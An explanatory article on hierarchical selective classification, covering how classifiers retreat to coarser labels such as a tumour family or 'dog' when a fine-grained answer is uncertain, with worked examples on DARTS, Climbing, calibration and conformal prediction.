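# Retreating to coarser predictions when a fine-grained answer cannot be trusted

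## What is a coarser answer, and why give one instead of refusing?

A coarser answer is a less specific answer that the specific one implies, such as "a dog" in place of "a golden retriever", or "1879" in place of an exact date in that year. A system that has only part of the answer can give a coarser one instead of refusing. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a brain scan. A classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, has learned to distinguish many types of brain tumour, some benign and some malignant. On one scan it cannot separate three malignant subtypes, and it gives each a confidence of 0.33. If the hospital accepts only answers with a confidence above, say, 0.9, it gets no answer for this patient. But all three subtypes are malignant and their confidences add up to 0.99, so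 the classifier could have reported "malignant" with the same threshold.

The program can do three things. It can guess one of the subtypes and be wrong about two times in three. It can refuse to answer, which avoids the error but withholds the finding that most needs quick action; Goren and colleagues point to delayed diagnosis as a consequence. Or it can give the coarser answer, "malignant", which is wrong about one time in a hundred if the confidences are sound. That answer is enough to get the patient seen quickly, but not to choose a treatment that depends on the subtype.

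Neuropathologists in Heidelberg do this arithmetic on real tumours. Their classifier reads DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA that differ between tumour types) and divides a total score of 1 among 91 classes, nine of which are for non-tumour tissue. Capper, Stichel and colleagues (2018), in *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, accept a class only if it scores at least 0.9. In their worked example, a glioblastoma scores 0.6 for one class and 0.2, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for five close relatives. No single class reaches 0.9, but the six form a family whose scores add up to 0.93, so the laboratory can report the family. It then adds the most likely subclass if that subclass scores at least 0.5, a cut-off that Capper and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily.

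The classifier has eight such families, and *Rapid brain tumor classification from sparse epigenomic data* reports that most of its misclassifications fell within them. The family answer is much safer here because it remains correct when the classifier confuses two classes in the same family. In 2026, Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues presented a successor in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*. It distinguishes 184 subclasses with 95 percent accuracy and reports its result at four levels, from subclass up to superfamily.

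### Refusing: risk and answer rate

The theory of refusal is older than that of coarsening, which borrows most of its vocabulary. In selective classification, a classifier may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 and define a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). For an input x, f names a class, and g outputs 1 to release that answer or 0 to withhold it. In practice, g usually compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold.

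Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. The answer rate is the average of g, which is the share of cases the system answers. The risk is the average loss over those answers, so refusals do not count as errors. With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. If a program answers 800 of 1,000 scans and gets 40 of those wrong, its answer rate is 0.8 and its risk is 0.05.

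Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the confidences are informative, also lowers the risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against the answer rate, which this literature usually calls coverage. At one end of the curve, the system answers every input and makes its usual mistakes, and at the other it rejects every input and makes none. Users normally want a point in between. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), for instance, the user sets the maximum tolerable risk, and the best selection function is the one that answers most often within that limit.

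El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that a learner required to have zero risk must reject every input under some data distributions, even when a linear classifier could classify everything perfectly and the learner is choosing among linear classifiers. A very strict limit on error may therefore leave most inputs unanswered, and a system that can only answer or refuse provides no information about those inputs.

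### Coarsening: what counts as correct

To coarsen an answer, a system needs the broader answers that it implies, which a label hierarchy supplies. This is a tree of classes whose leaves are the most specific classes. Each internal node is a broader class made up of the leaves below it, and the root contains everything. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) brought the idea to large-scale image recognition, with the example of a kangaroo, which is also a mammal, an animal and a living thing.

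An answer is hierarchically correct if it is the true leaf or one of its ancestors. For a photograph of a Labrador, "dog", "mammal" and "animal" are all correct, while "golden retriever" and "cat" are wrong. Moving from an answer to its ancestor can therefore turn a wrong answer into a right one, but never a right one into a wrong one. For one image in Goren and colleagues' work, the classifier's top leaf was "golden retriever", with a confidence of 0.29, and it was wrong. Any threshold above 0.29 makes the classifier give a broader class instead, which is correct.

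Confidence behaves the same way. An internal node's confidence is usually the sum of its leaves' confidences, so confidence in a class can never exceed confidence in its parent. As Deng and colleagues put it, nobody can be more sure that something is a dog than that it is an animal. There are several rules for choosing how far up the tree to go. A system can also express partial knowledge without a tree by returning a prediction set, a list of candidates that need not share a name.

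Sometimes the input lacks the detail needed for a fine-grained answer. *RealBirdID* (2026), a test of bird identification, includes photographs from which nobody could determine the species, and measures whether a model can still get the genus right. Even a better model could not identify the species in these photographs, so the choice is between giving the genus and not answering.

### Why accuracy is not enough

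If every ancestor counts as correct, a system can get a perfect score by always answering with the root. When Deng and colleagues wrote, the best system for sorting images into about 10,000 classes was right 16.7 percent of the time. A program that labelled every image "entity", the root, would have been always right but useless. Any measure of success must therefore reward specificity as well as correctness.

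The usual remedy counts how many possibilities an answer leaves open:

retained information = 1 − log(leaves under the node) / log(all leaves)

A leaf scores 1, because log 1 is 0, and the root scores 0. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the score. The Heidelberg family, with six of the 91 classes, scores 1 − log 6 / log 91 = 1 − 1.79/4.51, or about 0.60. Naming the exact class would give 6.5 bits of information, and naming the family gives 3.9. Very broad answers score low. A node that held 45 of the 91 classes would rule out about half of the possibilities but score only 0.16.

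Goren and colleagues average this quantity over all of a system's answers and plot risk against the average, which gives a hierarchical version of the risk-coverage curve. One of their image classifiers, working on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, had a risk of 0.13 when it always named a leaf. With the threshold at 0.77, the risk fell by more than two thirds, to 0.04, while the retained information fell by a fifth, to 0.8. Both risk and retained information are needed because the information formula does not depend on whether an answer is true, so a wrong leaf still scores 1. Deng and colleagues instead gave wrong answers no reward, so their average measures only correct information.

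The formula assumes that all leaves are equally likely beforehand, which is seldom true. If nine out of ten patients at a clinic had one of the six glioblastoma classes, the doctor would learn little from the family name, but it would still score 0.60. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, make the same assumption outside classification. They score dates by a similar formula, using lengths of time instead of numbers of leaves. They start from a window of 1,000 years and treat every day in it as equally likely, which gives a bare year a score of about 0.54 and an exact day a score of 1. They list this uniform prior as a limitation of their work, along with the neglect of context. A bare year, for example, is nearly worthless for casting a horoscope but more than enough for sorting biographies by century.

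### Calibration

All of this depends on the system's confidence matching how often it is correct. In a well-calibrated system, for example, 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct. To measure miscalibration, researchers commonly sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The result is called the expected calibration error.

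Refusal needs only a good ranking of answers from safest to riskiest, but coarsening needs calibrated confidences because it adds them up. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats ranking and calibration as separate properties with separate measures. Suppose a fault in the classifier squares every confidence. The order of the answers stays the same, so a hospital that lowers its threshold from 0.9 to 0.81 will refuse exactly the scans it refused before. But the three malignant subtypes, which had 0.33 each, now have 0.11 each. Their sum drops from 0.99 to 0.33, so "malignant" misses the threshold too. For this reason Goren and colleagues rescale the leaf confidences before adding them, and Capper and colleagues sum only calibrated scores.

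Language models can state their confidence in words or figures, but these statements are often inaccurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident mainly on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones. In one set, the models predicted a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gave the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, where a wider margin amounts to a coarser answer. For the 1-year margin, their average confidence was 34.2 percent, while the true chance was 9.6 percent. As the margin widened, they drifted towards underconfidence. A system that trusted these figures would give precise answers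 too readily and might withhold coarse answers that were safe to give.

Greater accuracy does not fix this by itself. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Ellinger and Groh estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question many times, but warn that a model can repeat a false association as consistently as a true one.

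### Coarsening is not hedging

Hedges such as "probably" and "I think" also convey doubt, but they leave the claim itself unchanged. Ellinger and Groh give the example of a language model that is asked repeatedly for Albert Einstein's date of birth and gives different days and months, all in 1879. The coarsened answer is "1879". A hedged answer, such as "probably 10 March 1879", does not show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year.

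Einstein's birthday was in fact 14 March. Anyone who copies the hedged date into a catalogue copies a mistake, because the "probably" tends to get lost on the way, while anyone who copies "1879" does not. The coarser answer is also easier to hold to account. It is true or false on its own, whereas a single "probably" survives either outcome and only a long run of them can show whether the word was apt. On the other side, a hedge keeps the best guess in view, which may suit a reader who has the means to check it. Nothing prevents a system from using both, and Ellinger and Groh suggest as much: "probably 1879" puts the doubt on the year. (The title of Deng and colleagues' paper uses "hedging" in the gambler's sense, and the paper is about coarsening.)

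### Three meanings of "coverage"

Papers on these methods use "coverage" for three different quantities. El-Yaniv and Wiener use it for the answer rate, the share of cases in which the system answers. Goren and colleagues (2024) use it for retained information, and *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) extends that usage to the fraction of a text's information that survives after a language model has made its doubtful claims vaguer. The later papers borrow the word because, in a hierarchy with nothing between the root and the leaves, every answer retains either all of the information or none, so average retained information equals the answer rate.

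The remaining meaning of coverage comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building prediction sets. *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies this method to recognising which operating system a device runs. Its "coverage guarantee" concerns the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, which is more clearly called "conformal coverage". A reported coverage of 0.8 might therefore mean that a system answered four in five cases, that its answers kept four fifths of their specificity, or that its prediction sets contained the true answer four times in five.

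## How does a classifier choose how far to retreat?

An example with five classes shows how the rules for coarsening differ. Suppose group A contains the leaves a1 and a2, and group B contains b1, b2 and b3. For one image, the classifier's confidences are 0.35 for a1, 0.10 for a2, 0.18 for b1, 0.18 for b2 and 0.19 for b3. The most likely leaf is in A, but B is the more likely group. Depending on the rule, a cautious system could answer a1, A, B or the root, which amounts to no answer.

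### Summing the leaves

Adding up the confidences of the leaves under each node gives 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 for A, 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.19 = 0.55 for B, and 1 for the root.

A classifier can instead work from the top down. It estimates the chance of each group, then the chance of each leaf within its group, and multiplies along the path. If A has 0.45 and a1 has 0.78 within A, a1 again ends up with 0.35. Valmadre (2022), in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points*, compared top-down classifiers with an ordinary "flat" one on photographs of 10,000 species. The flat classifier learned only the species, and its confidences were summed afterwards. It did better than the top-down classifiers at every level of caution, even though they learn the groups directly.

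Valmadre's explanation is that broad classes are too varied to learn as single classes. At the third of the taxonomy's seven levels, a classifier trained directly on that level got 82.7 percent of images right, while one trained on species got 87.3 percent right. But when Valmadre removed half of the species from training and tested on those, the top-down classifiers did slightly better than the flat one.

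### DARTS: a bonus for being right

Deng and colleagues turned the choice of node into an optimisation problem. Their algorithm, the Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search (DARTS), gives each node v a reward, which is its retained information in bits instead of on a scale from 0 to 1:

r(v) = log₂(all leaves) − log₂(leaves under v)

In the example, a leaf is worth 2.32 bits, A 1.32, B 0.74 and the root 0. A wrong answer earns nothing. The aim is to make the average reward R as high as possible while keeping the accuracy Φ at or above a required level, 1 − ε. DARTS combines the two in a Lagrange function, a standard device for optimising under a constraint:

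L = R + λ(Φ − (1 − ε))

The multiplier λ sets how much accuracy counts relative to information. Once λ is fixed, each image becomes a separate decision. A node is correct with probability p(v), and a correct answer earns its reward plus λ, so the best node is the one with the highest value of

(r(v) + λ) × p(v)

With λ at 0, a1 scores 2.32 × 0.35 = 0.81, A scores 0.59, B 0.41 and the root 0, so the answer is a1. Raising λ adds the same bonus to every correct answer, however vague, which favours nodes that are likely to be correct. With λ at 2, a1, A and B all score about 1.5 and the root scores 2. The answer changes from a1 to the root at a λ of about 1.25, and neither A nor B is chosen at any λ in between.

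DARTS finds the right λ by binary search, repeatedly measuring accuracy on held-out images and raising or lowering λ. Deng and colleagues proved that this finds the best solution if the confidences vary smoothly enough from image to image. If every image instead had the example's five confidences, accuracy would be 0.35 for any λ below 1.25 and 1 for any λ above it, so no λ would give an accuracy of 0.9. In their experiments, the search always came close to the target, unless the classifier already met the target with λ at 0.

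On 1,000 ImageNet classes, the flat classifier was right 41.5 percent of the time. With the accuracy requirement set at 90 percent, DARTS named a leaf for 28 percent of the images, an intermediate node for 55 percent and the root for 17 percent. Even with no accuracy requirement, DARTS retreated often enough to be right 70.5 percent of the time, and it still gave slightly more correct information than the flat classifier (0.423 against 0.415 of the maximum). These figures come from 2012 image classifiers, which were far weaker than today's. *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (Iqbal, 2019) later replaced the optimisation with a network that learns to pick the level for each image.

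DARTS constrains only the average accuracy, so it can return a1 with a confidence of 0.35 if safer answers on other images keep the average high enough. A hospital that wants every answer to have a confidence of at least 0.9 needs a rule that applies a threshold to each image.

### Max-Coverage and Climbing

A classifier can use either of two rules to choose how far to retreat. One of them, Max-Coverage, returns the most specific node whose confidence reaches the threshold. "Coverage" here means retained information. Valmadre proposed the rule under the name "confidence threshold inference", though Deng and colleagues had already used it as a baseline for DARTS.

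Climbing starts at the most likely leaf and moves up one parent at a time until it reaches a node that meets the threshold. Goren and colleagues named the rule, but the procedure is older. Valmadre attributes it to work by Davis and colleagues from 2019 and 2021. *Confident AI* (2022) also describes it, using the example of a Toyota sedan that is labeled a "car" because the user requires 90 percent confidence.

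At a threshold of 0.5, only B and the root qualify in the five-class example, and Max-Coverage returns B because it is the more specific of the two. Climbing starts at a1, which has only 0.35, moves to A, which has 0.45, and then to the root. It never considers B, because B is not an ancestor of a1. At other thresholds the answers are:

| Threshold | Max-Coverage | Climbing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | a1 | a1 |
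| 0.4 | A | A |
| 0.5 | B | root |
| 0.6 | root | root |

Suppose the true class is a1. Max-Coverage is right at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, wrong at 0.5, and right again at 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 for safety would therefore turn a correct answer into an error. Climbing is right at all four thresholds, although its answers at 0.5 and 0.6 are uninformative.

Goren and colleagues call the missing property monotonicity in correctness, meaning that raising the threshold never makes a correct answer incorrect. Climbing has it because a higher threshold can only move the answer further up the same path, and every ancestor of a correct answer is also correct. Both rules also have monotonicity in coverage, meaning that raising the threshold never makes an answer more specific. Another rule, Jumping, has neither property. It takes the most likely node at each level in turn, so in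 the example it goes straight from a1 to B. In Goren and colleagues' tests, Jumping did better than plain refusal but worse than the other two rules.

Raising λ can also move DARTS's answer from one branch to another. Valmadre points out that the answer need not move towards the root. If the example instead has confidences of 0.30 for a1, 0.02 for a2, 0.22 for b1, and 0.23 each for b2 and b3, the answer is a1 for low values of λ and B once λ passes about 0.51.

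Monotonicity in correctness matters most to people who adjust the threshold after seeing how a system behaves, since they can be sure that extra caution will not create new errors. It also gives every labelled example a single lowest threshold above which the answer is always right, which helps when setting a threshold to meet a promised accuracy. But it doesn't make Climbing the better rule for every image. In the original example, B is more likely to be right than A, and if the truth is b3, Max-Coverage at 0.5 gives a correct and useful answer and Climbing does not.

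The failure of Max-Coverage is also limited to thresholds below 0.5. Valmadre notes that above 0.5 all the qualifying nodes lie on one path from the root, because two separate groups cannot both have more than half of the total confidence. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore moves Max-Coverage up a single path, as it does Climbing. In this range Climbing returns either the same node as Max-Coverage or an ancestor of that node, so at any given threshold it is at least as safe and at most as specific. At the Heidelberg laboratory's cut-off of 0.9, choosing Climbing over Max-Coverage would gain a little safety and lose a little information.

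Thresholds in this upper range are common in practice. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and falls back to a higher level of the insect taxonomy when confidence is lower. At one level, almost 6 percent of predictions fell below the threshold and would have had no valid answer without the fallback.

### How much the rule matters

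Goren and colleagues compared the rules on 1,115 classifiers trained on ImageNet and six trained on iNat21, a collection of species photographs. For each classifier, they measured the area under the curve of risk against retained information. A smaller area means lower average risk across all levels of specificity. The baseline was plain refusal, which returns the root whenever the most likely leaf falls below the threshold.

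Climbing reduced the area more than twice as much as Max-Coverage on both datasets, with average reductions of 14.9 versus 6.9 percent on ImageNet and 23.9 versus 10.5 percent on iNat21. Goren and colleagues suggest that this is because most classifiers learn to recognise leaves, and Climbing uses this by starting from the most likely leaf.

The comparison was uneven, however. Climbing had the benefit of temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant, fitted on held-out data, before converting them to confidences. Max-Coverage and plain refusal did not. An appendix to the same paper gives the ImageNet results on equal terms:

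| Reduction in area against plain refusal | Max-Coverage | Climbing |
|---|---|---|
| No rule uses temperature scaling | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| All rules use temperature scaling | 11.1% | 12.5% |

Climbing still does better, but by about 1.4 percentage points instead of eight. Most of the eight-point difference came from better confidences rather than from the rule. The iNat21 comparison probably has the same flaw, since only Climbing includes temperature scaling as a specified step. Both rules beat plain refusal under either condition, so the evidence for coarsening is much stronger than the evidence for one rule over the other.

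The benefit also depends on how errors are weighted, and the risk in these figures weights them all equally. Goren and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with a loss that is smaller when the answer and the truth share a specific ancestor. In the five-class example, the loss for answering a1 would be 0.43 if the truth were a2, because both belong to A, and 1 if the truth were b1. With this loss, the reductions shrank to 4.7 percent for Climbing and 3.3 percent for Max-Coverage, probably because coarsening mostly prevents confusion between closely related classes, which this loss already treats as minor.

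In the same paper, DARTS did worse than Climbing when the accuracy target was strict. At a target of 90 percent, the two retained almost the same amount of information, 0.88 for DARTS and 0.87 for Climbing. At 99 percent, DARTS retained 0.22 and Climbing 0.40, though DARTS also missed the target by more. At the other extreme, setting λ to 0 does not make DARTS name a leaf every time, because it still answers with an internal node wherever that node has the higher expected reward.

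The choice of classifier can matter more than how it decides how far to retreat. Goren and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers with the same architecture and found that those built on CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, had an area under the hierarchical risk-coverage curve more than 40 percent smaller than their ordinary counterparts.

### Comparing classifiers at every threshold

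Before 2022, most papers on hierarchical classifiers compared them at a single setting. Valmadre argued that this can mislead and devised an efficient way to compare them at all thresholds.

For any one image, Max-Coverage can return only a few nodes, those for which no other node is both more confident and more informative. In the five-class example they are a1, A, B and the root, and the answer changes only at thresholds of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The algorithm therefore lists these change points for every image, merges the lists in order of confidence, and keeps a running total of how each change affects the score. A single pass gives the whole curve without rerunning the test for each threshold.

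Valmadre scored answers by precision, the share of the answer's information that is correct, and recall, the share of the true class's information that the answer captures. If the truth is a1, the answer A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.57. The wrong leaf a2 scores 0.57 on both, because it correctly implies A. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number.

At a threshold of 0.5, a method called Deep RTC had an F1 score of 71.7 on the species photographs, compared with 63.7 for the flat classifier. Even a crude method that trains a separate yes-or-no detector for every node scored 65.1. The ranking reversed when 95 percent of answers had to be correct. The flat classifier then had a recall of 45.9 percent, the separate detectors 26.8 percent and Deep RTC 17.6 percent.

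Part of the explanation is that the same threshold affected the methods differently. Deep RTC's F1 score at 0.5 was identical to its score when it always named a leaf, which suggests that it was hardly retreating. The flat classifier would have scored 69.9 if it had always named a leaf, so at 0.5 it was giving up some recall to make safer predictions. Testing both at 0.5 therefore compared a bold system with a cautious one, on a score that happened to favour boldness. Of the eight training methods that Valmadre tested, only two were consistently better than the flat classifier on the species photographs, and one of those did worse than it on ImageNet.

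### The best answer depends on the score

A ranking can also reverse when the classifier and its confidences stay exactly the same and only the metric changes. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025), in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, start from the metric and work out which rule is best for it. A metric assigns a cost C(h, y) to the answer h when the true leaf is y. If the confidences are accurate, the best answer is the one with the lowest expected cost:

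expected cost of h = sum over all leaves y of p(y) × C(h, y)

If only an exact leaf counts as correct, the best answer in the five-class example is a1, the most likely leaf. Suppose instead that the penalty is the number of steps through the tree from the answer to the true leaf. Each b leaf is one step from B and each a leaf is three, so B has an expected penalty of 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 = 1.9. The expected penalty is 2.0 for the root, 2.1 for A and 2.4 for a1, so B is now the best answer.

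Under this metric, moving from a node to one of its children brings the answer one step closer to the truth if the truth lies under that child, and one step further away if not. The move therefore reduces the expected distance only if the child's confidence is above 0.5, so the best answer is the deepest node with a confidence above 0.5, which is what Max-Coverage returns at that threshold. If the metric adds a penalty c for each level of depth, the required confidence rises to (1 + c)/2. With c at 0.2, it is 0.6, and the best answer in the example becomes the root. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a penalty of 0.8 per level, so setting a threshold implies a judgement about how serious errors are, even if that judgement is unstated.

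Other metrics have no such simple formula. For a broad family of them, Plaud and colleagues work out two confidence limits for each node. If the node's confidence is below the lower limit, the node cannot be the best answer, and if it is above the upper limit, the node's parent cannot be the best answer. This eliminates most of the tree, and the algorithm compares the expected losses of the few remaining nodes. On their image collections, it was about 60 times faster on average than checking every node.

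Plaud and colleagues found a clear reversal when they compared two ways of choosing an answer from the same confidences, produced by one classifier trained on 608 ImageNet classes. They scored both with the hierarchical F-score, which compares the answer and its ancestors with the true class and its ancestors. The parameter β sets the balance between precision and recall, with precision counting for more at 0.5 and recall at 2.

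| Rule applied to the same confidences | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest node above 0.5 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| Likeliest leaf | 89.3 | 89.2 |

Retreating to a coarser label is better than naming a leaf when false detail is a greater worry than missing detail. A metric that penalizes false detail more is no more correct than one that penalizes missing detail more, so a claim that one rule "outperforms" another means little unless the metric is given.

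The same point helps explain the conflicting results for DARTS. Deng and colleagues found that DARTS beat Max-Coverage, but they measured the average amount of correct information at a given accuracy, which is what DARTS maximises. Valmadre measured precision and recall, and found that DARTS with λ set to 0 did worse than simple thresholds. The underlying classifiers also differed, so the metric may not be the whole explanation.

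Matching the rule to the metric usually brings a modest gain. Plaud and colleagues report improvements of 1 to 5 percent over the average of the other rules on most metrics, and about 10 percent on tree distance. When a classifier is nearly certain, every sensible rule gives the same answer. The gains grew when they blurred the images, which spread the classifier's confidence across more classes. As they blurred a photograph of a golden retriever, the most likely leaf became wrong, while the rule designed for the F-score retreated to "hunting dog".

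Their rules are optimal only if the confidences are true probabilities, but a trained classifier's confidences are estimates. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, one of the stronger classifiers in the test, the rule that should in theory minimize tree distance averaged 0.83, while naming the most likely leaf averaged 0.81. A better rule cannot make up for poor confidences, which is consistent with the large effect of temperature scaling in the comparison of Climbing and Max-Coverage.

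DARTS, Max-Coverage and Climbing all return a single node, which Mortier, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) consider a very strong restriction in *Set-valued prediction in hierarchical classification with constrained representation complexity*. Their method lets the user limit how many nodes an answer may combine and how many leaves it may contain, then looks for the most probable answer within those limits. A system that locates photographs could then answer "France or the Netherlands" instead of retreating to "Europe". In the five-class example, "a1 or b3" has a confidence of 0.54, almost the same as B, but leaves two possibilities open instead of three. However, the only name that covers both leaves is the root's, and longer lists of this kind soon become hard to communicate.

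## What can be guaranteed about a coarser answer?

Every rule for coarsening relies on the classifier's confidences, and a threshold of 0.9 gives little protection if nodes with that confidence are right only 70 percent of the time. Conformal prediction can guarantee how often an answer will be correct even when the confidences are wrong, provided that some labelled examples are available to check them against. But the guarantee holds only on average over many cases, and poor confidences make the answers vaguer.

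### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set, n labelled examples that played no part in training, and a tolerated share of misses, α. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score each calibration example by how badly its true label fits, for instance 1 minus the classifier's confidence in that label.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
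3. For a new input, return every label that scores no higher than the cutoff.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest calibration score and nine scores lie above it.

The resulting prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Random draws from one population are exchangeable, but scans from a newly installed machine may not be exchangeable with the calibration scans. The score of the new input's true label is unknown, but if there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when combined with the 99 calibration scores. The set contains the true label whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least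 1 − α, and ties can only raise it.

The proof does not require calibrated confidences. Squaring every confidence would preserve the order of the scores and leave the prediction sets unchanged. If the confidences were random numbers, the sets would still contain the truth nine times in ten, but only because they would be very large. The calibration set does need to be large enough. With eight examples and α = 0.1, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so only the full list of labels keeps the guarantee.

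Suppose the cutoff is 0.85, so the prediction set includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.15. In the five-class example, the confidences are 0.35 for a1, 0.10 for a2, 0.18 each for b1 and b2, and 0.19 for b3, so the set is {a1, b1, b2, b3}.

### Naming the set

This set does not translate well into a coarser answer. The only single node that contains a1 and all three b leaves is the root, which also contains a2 and so rules nothing out. Describing the set exactly takes two nodes, a1 and B, so its representation complexity, the smallest number of nodes that can describe it, is 2.

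The 2022 method that limits how many nodes an answer may combine came with no guarantee, and its sets sometimes contained the true class half the time or less. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) added a guarantee with two algorithms.

The simpler algorithm returns one node and moves up the tree from the most likely leaf, as Climbing does. For each calibration example, it records the confidence of the first node on the way up that contains the true leaf. The cutoff is the usual quantile of these confidences. With a cutoff of 0.9, the algorithm passes a1 (0.35) and A (0.45) in the five-class example and ends at the root, which has a confidence of 1. Large jumps like this make answers vaguer than the guarantee requires, so the algorithm sometimes stops one node early, with a probability that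 depends on the size of the jump. Here it returns A with probability (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.18. Calibration uses the same randomization, so the guarantee holds.

The disadvantage of the random step is that two identical scans can get different answers. But without it, the algorithm returned the root for every image in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes.

The other algorithm allows an answer to combine up to r nodes. It adds classes in order of confidence, and after each addition it finds the smallest union of at most r nodes that contains all the classes added so far. With r = 2, the five-class example gives a1, then "a1 or b3", then "a1 or B", then the root, with confidences of 0.35, 0.54, 0.90 and 1. At a cutoff of 0.9, the answer is "a1 or B".

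Mortier and colleagues tested both algorithms on six collections with a target of 90 percent. Conformal coverage, the share of sets that contained the true class, was between 89.9 and 90.1 percent in every case below, but the average number of classes in an answer varied greatly:

| Collection | Classes | Any set | Up to three nodes | One node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
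| Mouse brain cells | 93 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Caltech-101 (photographs) | 97 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia text) | 219 | 0.9 | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 256 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 44.7 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 (plant photographs) | 1,000 | 25.5 | 389.7 | 520.9 |

The "any set" column shows results for split conformal prediction with the simple score above. Averages below 1 mean that some sets were empty, which can happen when a classifier is right more often than the target requires. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much using the tree enlarges the sets, because the tree algorithms score examples by accumulated confidence, which produces larger sets even without the tree. On DBpedia, a method that used accumulated confidence and ignored the tree averaged 11.3 classes per set.

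An answer that covers 521 of 1,000 plant species is almost useless, however reliably it contains the right one. The classifier identified only 42 percent of these plants correctly, and the taxonomy has three levels (family, genus and species). When the classifier confuses plants from different families, the only node that contains them all is the root. For one photograph of *Lotus corniculatus*, a yellow wildflower, the one-node algorithm returned all 1,000 species. When allowed up to three nodes, it returned that species and two others that look like it. A hierarchy makes prediction sets easier to name only if the classifier tends to confuse classes that are close together in the tree.

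The same problem arises when the tree is artificial. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) applies the one-node algorithm to the record of an AI agent's actions, to find the step where the agent went wrong. The steps are the leaves of a binary tree, so each node covers an unbroken stretch of the record. If the error could be in step 2 or step 3 of a four-step run, the only node that contains both is the entire run, because the tree's first split falls between them.

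### Choosing the cheapest description

Den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, leave the number of nodes open and give each possible answer a cost:

cost = number of nodes + β × number of leaves they contain

A larger β favours specific answers. The five-class tree has five "cuts", sets of nodes that together contain every leaf exactly once. The method applies the same cutoff to each cut and keeps the nodes that pass. With a minimum confidence of 0.15 and β = 0.25, the results are:

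| Cut | Nodes that pass | Leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1, b2, b3 | a1, b1, b2, b3 | 4 | 5.00 |
| a1, a2, B | a1, B | 4 | 3.00 |
| A, b1, b2, b3 | A, b1, b2, b3 | 5 | 5.25 |
| A, B | A, B | 5 | 3.25 |
| root | root | 5 | 2.25 |

The root wins, and "a1 or B" would win only if β were above 1, meaning that the benefit of ruling out one more leaf outweighs the penalty for adding one more name.

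Choosing among several valid sets can break the guarantee, because the best-scoring set may score well because it leaves out the true answer. Den Hengst and colleagues prevent this by applying the leaves' confidence threshold to every cut of the hierarchy. A node's confidence is at least as high as that of any leaf below it, so if the true leaf passes, every node above it passes too. Every candidate set then contains the true answer, and any of them is safe to choose. When they gave each cut its own threshold instead, coverage on ImageNet fell to 93.2 percent against a target of 98 percent.

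A shared cutoff also keeps the answers at different levels consistent. Calibrating each level separately, as *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* describes, gives a valid guarantee for each level, but the sets can include a child without its parent, such as a version of Windows when the set of system families does not include Windows. The chance that every set contains the truth can also be lower than the guarantee for each level. With three levels at 90 percent each, it might be only 70 percent.

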